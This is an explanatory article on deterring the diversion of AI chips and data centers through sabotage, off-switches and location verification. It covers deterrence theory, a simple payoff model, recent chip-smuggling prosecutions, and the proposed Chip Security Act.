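# Sabotage and Verification as Deterrents Against the Diversion of AI Compute

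## What does it mean to divert AI compute, and who might do it?

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the specialized chips that supply it. Diverting compute means moving it to a user, place or purpose that the governing rules do not allow. Smugglers do this when they carry chips past export controls. A government could do it by seizing a foreign company's data center, and a member of a joint project could do it by keeping the shared machines for itself. Governments and researchers have proposed to deter such acts by combining verification, which shows where chips are and how they are being used, with sabotage, which disables or destroys them.

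Many of the hardware mechanisms for governing AI compute are still only proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 of them by feasibility, from deployable today to speculative, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

### Chips, operations and weights

An AI chip is a processor built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's H100, to which other AI chips are commonly compared. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define an AI chip as a circuit designed mainly for AI computations, but acknowledge that no sharp line separates such chips from others. They therefore base their limits on a cluster's total speed rather than a list of products.

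A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as a multiplication. Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by the FLOP it performs each second. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. The H100 chip has a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, one H100 would need about 640 years to repeat GPT-4's training, and 10,000 of them would need 23 days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed. A diverter would therefore gain a great deal of training power from a whole data center but little from a handful of chips.

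Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who copies them has the model.

### Where the word "diversion" comes from

In export control, diversion means that goods reach an end user or end use that the exporting state did not permit, often through a third country. Ansari uses the word in this sense, and points out that US chip controls rely on officials to detect diversion through third countries but provide no means of doing so.

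"Diversion" has a more exact meaning in nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programs to verify that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. It introduced the term in 1961. According to Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a state diverted material, facilities or equipment supplied by the agency, under the first definition, if it used them for a military purpose or in breach of another condition of the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then made preventing diversion "from peaceful uses to nuclear weapons" the purpose of inspections.

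Carlson considers nuclear material diverted as soon as a state uses it for a prohibited purpose, even if it never leaves the facility. He thinks the IAEA's 2001 glossary caused confusion by describing diversion as the undeclared removal of declared material from a facility. Under that definition, a state could avoid a charge of diversion by never declaring the material. Both points apply to compute. Control of a data center can change without any chips moving, and hidden capacity, meaning compute that the monitoring side does not know about, can breach an agreement just as declared compute can.

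Safeguards law also suggests what should count as proof of diversion. The model agreement under the treaty refers to diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to find a bomb. Carlson adds that the agency cannot treat every unexplained gap as diversion. The evidence has to make diversion more likely than not, and the agency must seriously consider any reasonable explanation the state offers. An inspector who finds an empty rack would face the same problem, because the missing chips might be in a forbidden cluster or in a repair shop.

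The analogy is loose in one respect. All the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states accept the same prohibition, but the rule governing a given chip may be an export license, a contract with a host government, or a treaty that exists only in draft. Whether an act counts as diversion depends on which of these applies.

### Four cases

**Smuggling after export.** The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023. Suppose a trading company in a third country orders 1,000 H100s, names itself as the end user, and ships them on to a Chinese developer. The trading company profits from the resale, and the developer gains compute it could not buy legally, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in about eight months if the chips ran at their rated speed. The exporting government wants to stop the sale, but its officials lose track of the chips once they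 leave port. Smuggling provides only hardware, without model weights, trained staff, or a building with enough power to run the chips.

**Seizure by the host state.** Suppose a US cloud company runs a data center abroad, and the host government, after a quarrel with Washington, places the site under state administration. The government gains a working cluster, including its power, cooling and network, along with any model weights stored there. The company, its customers and its home government all want to prevent this. But a host state that relies on foreign operators is also exposed to the legal claims of the operators' home jurisdiction, a concern that *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examines in a review of 775 data centers outside the United States. An off-switch that reassures the owner is therefore likely to alarm the host.

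**Capture by an invader.** Suppose an army occupies a region where a company has built a large training cluster. The invader gains what the host state gained in the previous case and also deprives the defender of it. Here, though, the host government and the owner both want to stop the cluster from being diverted, so the government might welcome a destruct mechanism aimed at an occupying army even if it would never accept one aimed at itself. But the army may want to destroy the cluster rather than use the chips, in which case a threat to destroy the site would not deter it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats data centers that serve militaries as plausible wartime targets and compares them with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists.

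**Defection by a partner.** *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, describes a coalition of democracies that jointly builds AGI, an AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States. Forethought worries that the United States might take full control of the data centers once AGI exists. The other members would then lose their say in the use of a system they helped pay for. They therefore want a check that works even against the strongest partner.

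A party to an arms-control treaty could defect less visibly by running a forbidden training job inside a facility it has already declared. In either case, the defector starts with lawful access and probably has its own guards at the facility.

### Why chips are a practical point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the usual case for governing AI through hardware. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that draws a lot of power; a site with 10,000 H100s uses roughly 10 megawatts. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that a seller or a state can withhold. They are also quantifiable, so a rule can set a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16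 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and even at their full rated speed they would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Few firms make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, set out the main steps:

- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
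- TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor.
- TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into a finished AI chip.

So few companies handle new frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect states could track each one from the factory to its place in a data center, and could halt production altogether if tracking failed. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 each.

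That concentration helps much less with chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. The bottleneck may not last, either. Ansari argues that the period in which a few manufacturers can enforce hardware rules is already narrowing.

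### What escapes control of the chips

The clearest limitation of an off-switch is that it can stop the cluster that trained a model but not a copy of the weights that has left the site. A thief needs chips to run the model, so controlling hardware still helps somewhat after a theft, though running a model takes far less compute than training it. Deterring weight theft therefore requires other kinds of threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals weights or attacks AI infrastructure.

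Better algorithms weaken the control more slowly and more widely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take under 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in three years, and a rule with a fixed FLOP threshold would miss most of the runs it was meant to catch. Progress also comes in jumps, such as the 7.2-fold saving in compute that the same research attributes to the transformer alone, the network design behind current language models.

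How much this matters for deterrence is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that threats against large data centers can slow AI development but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually make it possible to go beyond today's frontier without such data centers. Belfield accepts that his proposals would become much less useful if algorithms or distributed training improved enough. Scher and colleagues respond by limiting AI research as well as chips, though they admit that limiting research is normally a bad idea. If the threefold trend continues, chip controls will work only for a time, and how long depends on how small a cluster the rules can require inspectors to be able to find.

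### Verification, disabling and destruction

Verification stops nothing by itself. Inspectors, cameras and location checks produce evidence, and somebody then has to act on it.

One option is to disable the chips with an off-switch, which stops or slows them without the holder's consent. Under offline licensing, one version of this idea, a chip works fully only while it holds a current, cryptographically signed license, so the issuing authority can disable it by not renewing the license. A disabled chip can in principle return to service, which makes disabling easier to use and to forgive than destruction. Destruction permanently takes the compute away from everyone, including the rightful owner, so it works better against an invader than in a dispute between partners.

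Sabotage covers both disabling and destruction, and it can be agreed or hostile. It is agreed when the parties accept the mechanism beforehand. In Forethought's project, for example, members would accept switches that each founding member's leaders could use. Sabotage is hostile when one state hacks or bombs another's data center without that consent. Both kinds may leave the chips equally useless, but consent changes the legal position and the likelihood of retaliation. Some plans fall between the two. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the parties would agree in advance that they may disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions fail, but the target could be a state that never signed.

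Four proposals use these tools in different proportions. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival states would respond to any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced MAIM, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends it against critics. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", a joint project named after the international satellite organization, would give the United States 52% of the votes and would rely on shared off-switches and divided, encrypted weights to restrain it. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would gather most frontier compute in a few sites under an international body, and member states could shut those sites down with a collective off-switch or, in extreme cases, by force. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the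 United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence and verifies the halt by tracking and monitoring chips.

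## When does the threat of losing compute deter a diversion?

All four proposals rely on deterrence. A party that expects to lose the compute, or to suffer for taking it, should leave it alone. Much of the theory comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes deterrence as influencing another party's choices by influencing how it expects the deterrer to act. Deterrence requires some conflict and some common interest, so it applies between friends and between enemies. The same theory therefore covers off-switches aimed at coalition partners and at rivals.

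### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives arming an ally as an example of denial and economic sanctions as an example of punishment. An off-switch works mainly by denial, because a host state that seizes a data center is left with chips that won't run. When smuggled chips are disabled, the buyer loses the use of them, but the smuggler has usually been paid by then. Prosecution affects the smuggler directly, whereas denial does so only if buyers stop paying for chips they expect to lose.

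Drawing on earlier research on deterrence, MIRI considers credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, but weak unless it makes the unwanted act almost certain to fail. It lists seven conditions for success. The unwanted act must require crossing a red line, which the deterring side must be able to monitor and must communicate clearly. The other party must believe that the deterring side has both the capability and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must also exceed the net gain, and the other party must respond to losses and gains. The first condition can be hard to meet for compute, because a host government could take control of a data center by replacing its managers one at a time, without any single act that counts as seizure.

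### Making the threat believable

Carrying out a threat often hurts the party that made it. A cloud company that shuts down its own cluster abroad loses revenue and cuts off customers who did nothing wrong. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) analyzes threats that the threatener would have no incentive to carry out. Such a threat works only if the threatener binds itself in advance. The more certain the response looks, the less likely it is to be needed.

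One advantage of an off-switch over pure punishment is that the owner still has a reason to use it after deterrence has failed, because disabling the seized chips stops the new holder from using them. But the owner may prefer to negotiate for the return of a working data center.

Schelling describes several ways to commit oneself to carrying out a threat. A threatener can stake its reputation, or hand the decision to an agent who is paid to carry out the threat and does not suffer the consequences. It can also minimize its own discretion by tying the threat to visible acts rather than intentions. Those acts may be harmless in themselves, as when a rule penalizes carrying a weapon rather than using it. For a data center, the trigger could be a broken tamper-evident seal or a missed inspection, since both are much easier to establish than a forbidden training run.

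Another tactic is to leave the other party the last clear chance to avoid the outcome. Offline licensing does this to some extent, because a host state that blocks an inspection knows that, unless it changes course, the compute will shut down when the license expires. The issuer does not have to order an attack, but it does have to resist pressure to renew the license.

Schelling also recommends dividing a large threat into small ones. In his example, a donor's threat to end all foreign aid might not be believed, because carrying it out would hurt both sides so much. A threat to make a small cut for each misuse of funds is believable, and making the first few cuts makes the threat of further ones more believable. An owner of chips could similarly disable 5% of a cluster for each missed inspection. A diverter can use the same tactic. If the owner can only threaten one large penalty, the diverter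 can advance in steps too small to justify it. Graduated penalties address this problem, but they leave most of the chips running for longer.

### Compute as a hostage

Rulers once exchanged hostages to secure agreements that no court could enforce. Schelling treats the nuclear balance of terror as a modern version of this practice. A state that leaves its population undefended makes its people hostages even though they stay at home. By the same reasoning, compute is a hostage whenever a partner can seize or disable it, either because it is on the partner's territory or because the partner controls an off-switch for the chips. A foreign-owned data center can give each side a hostage, since the host state can seize the chips and the owner can shut off services that the host's ministries and companies depend on.

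The economist Oliver Williamson (1983) applied the idea to trade in *Credible Commitments*, which observes that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialized investments. A data center is such an investment, since its owner cannot cheaply move it once it is built. Commitments are reciprocal acts that safeguard a relationship, while threats are unilateral attempts to preempt an advantage. Partners who agree to install off-switches on each other's clusters are therefore exchanging commitments, but a buyer will see a threat if the seller keeps a switch that the buyer never accepted.

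How valuable must the hostage be? Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, answers with a simple game. One player decides whether to trust another, who then honors or abuses that trust. Honoring it pays the second player *R*, and abusing it pays a larger amount, *T*. Without a hostage, the second player would cheat, so the first player refuses to trust and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Now let the second player post a hostage that it values at *K* and forfeits if it cheats. Cooperation becomes a stable outcome if

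*K* > *T* − *R*.

A partner that would gain 100 by taking over a joint cluster and 40 by continuing to share it must therefore post a hostage worth more than 60.

In Raub's game, a player who cheats forfeits the hostage automatically, but someone usually has to order a compute shutdown, and a government that still values the alliance may hesitate. A hostage can also be worth more to one side than to the other. Raub, following Williamson, distinguishes its value to the giver, which discourages cheating, from its value to the holder, which compensates for betrayal. Chips may be worth as much to the host state as to their owner, so a host with physical custody may have a reason to keep them even if the owner has behaved well. An off-switch avoids part of that problem because its holder can deprive the partner of compute but gains none by doing so.

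Schelling's main objection to hostages is that neither side can be sure what the other values. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he loves her. A state with a second cluster at home may care little about losing the one abroad, and its partner may not know that the second cluster exists. Verification can therefore strengthen a hostage arrangement by finding hidden capacity, whether or not it also detects a breach.

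### Why the party that complies must be left alone

A threat can fail because the threatened party expects to suffer whether or not it complies. Schelling illustrates this with another game. If the threatened party defies the demand, it gets 5 if it escapes punishment and 1 if it is punished. If it complies, it gets 4 if the other side leaves it alone and 0 if the other side harms it anyway. The other side would gain by harming it, so the threatened party expects 0 from complying and defies, since even punishment would leave it with 1. The threat works only if the other side also promises not to harm the threatened party when it complies.

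In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), Pauly calls this promise coercive assurance and argues that even severe and believable threats can fail without it. His book *The Art of Coercion* (2025) cites studies in which US threats succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the counting method. These rates suggest that superior power is not enough, but they are a poor guide to how often deterrence works, because a threat that prevents an act may leave no crisis to count.

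The book describes an "assurance dilemma": steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable. An off-switch that one official can use within minutes is a stronger threat than one that needs several approvals, but it also gives a compliant host more to fear. Pauly identifies three reasons why a target may doubt the promise, and each has a counterpart in compute:

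- The coercer has several demands. An owner might use a switch meant to prevent seizure to win a dispute over tariffs.
- More than one party can inflict the punishment. A host may satisfy one member of a coalition and still lose its chips to another, a danger that depends on the coalition's voting rules.
- Compliance reveals information. A declaration that lists every cluster also tells a rival where to strike.

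Pauly's historical evidence comes from nuclear programs. After the Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons program and admitted inspectors, though it never disclosed everything. Its leaders came to believe that compliance would never end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Libya gave up its program in 2003, after the United States and Britain had privately shared intelligence to show that they already knew most of what a concession would reveal. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to topple Muammar Qaddafi. A government considering an off-switch today might conclude that accepting one would not protect it from later attack.

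Iran's record is more mixed. Pauly attributes its 2015 nuclear agreement partly to an American decision to separate the nuclear program from disputes over missiles and foreign policy, while other accounts emphasize new leaders and the rewards on offer. But in 2003, Iran scaled back its weapons work under military threat without receiving any assurance, though it kept part of the program in forms that were easier to deny. A frightening enough threat may therefore win partial compliance with little assurance, but partial compliance is a poor result if a small hidden cluster is dangerous.

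### A simple model

The following model combines these conditions. Its numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real state. Let *q* be the chance that a diversion meets an effective response:

*q* = (chance of detection) × (chance the response is ordered) × (chance it works).

If there is no effective response, the diverter receives the full gain, *B*. If there is one, the diverter keeps the share *f* that it gained beforehand and suffers an added loss, *L*. On average, diversion is worth

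(1 − *q*)*B* + *q*(*fB* − *L*).

Complying is worth *C*, and deterrence holds when *C* exceeds the value of diversion. A higher *q* or a lower *f* strengthens denial, and a higher *L* strengthens punishment.

Suppose a host state is considering whether to seize a data center. Let *B* = 100, *C* = 40, *L* = 20 and *f* = 0.2, with a 0.9 chance of detection and a 0.9 chance that an ordered response works.

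| Case | *q* | Value of diverting | Value of complying | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 chance that leaders order the response | 0.567 | 43.3 | 40 | No |
| 0.8 chance that leaders order it | 0.648 | 35.2 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.8 chance, but the diverter gains half of *B* first | 0.648 | 54.6 | 40 | No |
| 0.8 chance, *f* = 0.2, with a 10% risk of being hit while complying | 0.648 | 35.2 | 34 | No |

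**Political will.** The first two cases differ only in how likely leaders are to act. Rearranging the formula gives the minimum *q* for deterrence:

*q* > (*B* − *C*) / ((1 − *f*)*B* + *L*).

Here the minimum *q* is 60/100, or 0.6. This is Raub's condition with uncertainty added. The temptation is still 60, but the diverter loses the 100 only with probability *q*. Better technology can make up for some hesitation by leaders. With perfect detection, *q* would be 0.63 even if they acted only 70% of the time, which is enough to deter the host. But *q* can never exceed the chance that leaders act, so if that chance is below 60%, no improvement in detection or in the switch will deter the host.

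**Speed.** If the diverter can gain half of *B* before the response, the minimum *q* rises to about 0.86. Even if leaders were certain to act, *q* would reach only 0.81, because the other two chances are 0.9 each. At the original *q* of 0.648, the response must arrive before the diverter has gained about 27% of *B* to deter the diversion. Under offline licensing, the length of the license limits how long diverted chips keep working, which helps limit *f*. It helps less against a diverter who wants the model weights, since copying them may take little time.

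A heavier penalty could compensate for a slow response. With *f* = 0.5, deterrence would hold again if *L* rose from 20 to about 43. But a heavier penalty also does more harm when it is mistakenly imposed on a party that has complied.

**False alarms.** In the last case, a compliant host has a 10% chance of losing the 40 and also suffering the loss of 20. Complying is then worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20, or 34. Deterrence fails once the risk exceeds 8%, even though the host has no more to gain from diverting and the threat is just as strong. If *L* were 43 instead of 20, the same 10% risk would reduce the value of complying to 31.7, which illustrates the assurance dilemma.

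More sensitive monitoring can weaken deterrence. Schelling explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given expenditure, reducing one error generally increases the other. Suppose the risk of a wrongful shutdown is 5%, so that complying is worth 37 and deterrence holds. A more sensitive alarm then raises the chance of detection from 90% to 95% but also raises the risk of a wrongful shutdown to 15%. The value of diverting falls to 31.6, but the value of complying falls further, to 31, so deterrence fails.

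### A leader who expects a decisive advantage

The model holds *B* at 100, but some leaders may value success far more highly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a possible "strategic monopoly", in which one state's AI leaves rivals subject to its will. With *q* at 0.648, deterrence fails once *B* exceeds about 110. Above 300, even a response that is certain to come fails to deter, because the fifth of the gain obtained before the response exceeds the added loss and the value of complying combined.

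A decisive advantage might instead be all or nothing, in which case an interrupted project gains nothing and *f* is zero. A response that was certain to come would then always deter, but real responses are uncertain. If *B* were 1,000, *q* would have to exceed 94% to deter a diversion. Critics of MAIM emphasize this difficulty.

Fear of a rival also lowers the value of complying. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if they believed the alternative was to fall behind. If a leader thinks restraint would let someone else win, *C* might be 20 rather than 40, which raises the minimum *q* from 0.6 to 0.8. Verifying that the rival is also holding back could therefore improve deterrence by raising *C*, even without a stronger threat.

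Leaders may also not base their choices on average outcomes. MIRI notes that a cautious government might reject a gamble with a high chance of losing a huge investment, even if the expected payoff favored it. The same uncertainty might lead another government to assume the worst and act early. The model cannot show which reaction is more likely.

### A party that can rebuild elsewhere

In the model, an effective response ends the diversion, but a party with hidden capacity may continue at another site. If it can recover a further 30 points of gain there, its position is the same as if it had gained half of *B* before the response, and diverting is again worth 54.6. Sabotaging a training run may achieve even less because, as MIRI points out, developers can restart from the last version saved before the damage.

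This limit affects some diverters much more than others. A small state that relies on imported chips cannot easily replace a disabled cluster, and it also risks losing future supplies, which adds to *L*. A great power with its own chip industry can absorb the loss of one site. Off-switches will therefore probably deter dependent hosts and commercial buyers better than they deter the states whose AI projects cause the most concern.

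### Pressure to act before the switch is used

According to Schelling, the best defense against a threat is to carry out the act before anyone makes the threat. A host state that learns its next shipment of chips will have off-switches might seize the current cluster before that shipment arrives. Suppose the owner's older methods have only a 0.5 chance of disabling that cluster, and the other two chances are 0.9 and 0.8. Then *q* falls to 0.36 and diverting is worth 64. An owner would do better to install the switches before delivering the chips than to announce that later chips will have them.

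Mutual suspicion can create the same pressure even when neither side wanted a confrontation. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether each side's fear of what the other fears can multiply a small initial chance of attack, even between rational players. For example, a host that suspects the owner of planning a shutdown might prepare to run the data center without the owner's staff. The owner sees the preparations and becomes readier to use the switch. Each step raises the host's risk of losing the compute while it is still complying. In the example above, that risk needs to reach only 8% for seizure to look better to the host.

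Reversible shutdowns would reduce this pressure. If a wrongful shutdown lasted a few weeks and the host lost only a tenth of *C*, a 10% risk would lower the value of complying from 40 to 39.6, and deterrence would still hold. The host would need good reason to believe that the owner would restore the chips after an inspection cleared the host. The owner would also have to keep the chips off if the inspection found a diversion.

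## How can the location of an exported chip be checked?

The chance of detection is the first of the three chances that make up *q* in the model above. Officials who rely on shipping papers and occasional warehouse visits have a poor chance of detecting diverted chips, because smugglers can falsify the papers and deceive the visitors. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, usually based on how long the chip takes to respond to a signal. By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring some form of check on exported AI chips, and Nvidia had announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its tracking software.

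### How smugglers move chips

Smuggling usually begins with a legal export, according to Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips lawfully, and smugglers then relabel them and ship them to China. By the time anyone asks questions, the shell company has disappeared. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data center.

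In the best-documented case, prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers made by a US company that the indictment doesn't name but that is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. According to the indictment, as Exame reported in *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million worth allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes within a few weeks in spring 2025. At roughly $31,000 per H100, that sum would buy about 16,000 chips, or somewhat fewer after paying for the rest of each server. At their rated speed, 16,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in about two weeks.

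Prosecutors say the group also deceived a government inspector. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes how workers used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto thousands of nonworking dummy servers in a warehouse. The real servers had already gone to China when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect them.

According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, one of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. His plea confirms the conspiracy, but not every figure in the indictment. At that point, Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw had pleaded not guilty and faced trial on 2 November, and the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang was a fugitive,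 according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

*Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that, in another case, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The export-control charge in the Super Micro case carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

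Other recent cases rest on charges:

- In November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of exporting hundreds of Nvidia chips through a front company called Janford Realtor, as Maruccia reported in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.
- In September 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China.
- On 1 October 2026, US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with smuggling over $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* covers both this case and the Taiwanese one.

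Nobody knows how much AI hardware has been diverted. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified only $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional smuggling routes between 2022 and 2025. It also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation in Singapore and the United States, but those purchases are not proven diversions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has counted every chip Megaspeed deployed.

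### Timing a chip's reply

A dummy server can carry a genuine serial number, but it cannot produce a genuine chip's cryptographic signature. The method that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* combines that signature with a measurement of time:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge, such as a random number.
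2. The chip signs a reply with a private key that no other chip has.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
4. The server converts that time into a distance.

Because the challenge is unpredictable, the holder cannot prepare the reply in advance. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the signal's speed, the distance *d* must satisfy

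*d* ≤ *vt* / 2.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds (ms), the signal can have traveled at most 3,000 km there and back, since light travels about 300,000 km per second. The chip is therefore at most 1,500 km away. Light travels through glass fiber at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit drops to about 1,000 km if the whole route is fiber.

The usefulness of that limit depends on where the server is. A 10 ms reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, but the same reply time to a server in Bangkok does not, because the Chinese border is only about 800 km from there. Ruling out China from Bangkok would require a reply within about 5 ms, which puts the chip no more than 750 km away.

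Signals take indirect routes and wait in queues, so most chips are much closer than the speed-of-light limit. Some methods therefore estimate the distance from typical internet delays, which is more precise but easier to cheat. If a regulator assumed 50 km for each millisecond of round-trip time, a smuggler with a direct private fiber line could place a chip 900 km away and have it reply in 9 ms, so that it appeared to be within 450 km. The speed-of-light limit of 1,350 km would still be correct.

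Measurements from one server can only place the chip within a circle around that server. With several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues cite one protocol that still works when an attacker controls some of the servers, and other methods that compare the measurements with past data for each server.

Ordinary GPS is poorly suited to checking a chip's location because its signals are too weak to penetrate data center walls and are easy to fake. O'Gara and colleagues think authenticated satellite signals could help near sensitive borders, where accuracy matters most. The chip's owner would have to install antennas and perhaps a secure clock.

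The delay-based method looks cheap. IAPS estimates, according to Transformer, that it would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s using rented cloud servers. IAPS researchers also think Nvidia could deploy the necessary firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, for less than $1 million and perhaps within six months. In 2025, industry groups disputed that the method was ready and asked Congress for a feasibility review before any mandate. O'Gara and colleagues raise questions that a demonstration on a few chips doesn't answer, including how accurate the method would be near restricted countries and whether it could check millions of chips without many false alarms.

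### How a smuggler might defeat the check

A smuggler's most direct attack is to extract the chip's private key and load it onto another device, which can then answer from the approved site while the real chip runs elsewhere. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key. Forwarding each challenge from the approved site to a distant chip works less well, because the extra distance adds delay.

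Attackers could also tamper with a landmark server's clock or flood the server with traffic so that it cannot take measurements. An internet provider that colludes with the smuggler could make some of these attacks easier. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using many well-protected servers and repeating the measurements.

A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but this only enlarges the circle within which the chip could be. Regulators could treat any chip as suspect unless the measurements rule out a restricted location. Smugglers would then gain nothing by adding delay, but honest customers with poor connections would also come under suspicion.

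### When a chip stops answering

A chip that does not respond to a location check may have been smuggled, but it may also have a broken network link or be in a secure data center that deliberately keeps its machines off the internet. The last successful check shows only where the chip was at that time. If 1% of 100,000 tracked chips fail to respond on a given day, inspectors have 1,000 chips to account for, even if none were stolen. They would have more reason to worry if all 1,000 stopped responding at one site on the same night than if they were scattered across many sites.

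A chip that doesn't answer a location check keeps working, whereas under offline licensing it would stop when its license expired. An exporting government that relies on location checks therefore has to respond in other ways, by questioning the owner, sending inspectors, refusing further sales or prosecuting. Those responses should worry a cloud company that needs more chips next year much more than a shell company that plans to disappear.

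### Using a chip without moving it

A chip can pass every location check while a prohibited user runs it from another country. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, some Chinese AI companies rent overseas data centers with Nvidia chips instead of buying the chips. The signed reply identifies the chip but doesn't show who is using it or what model is being trained. To detect this kind of remote use, officials would need customer records or some way to check the computation.

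The US government has begun to treat remote access to chips as a separate problem. On 17 November 2026, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries that Chinese companies had used for remote training. New federal rules on remote access took effect two days later, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

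### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, followed with a House version a week later. Foster had earlier wanted to require chips that would not start up without a valid license. Neither Cotton's text nor a version that Huizenga offered in June 2026 requires this.

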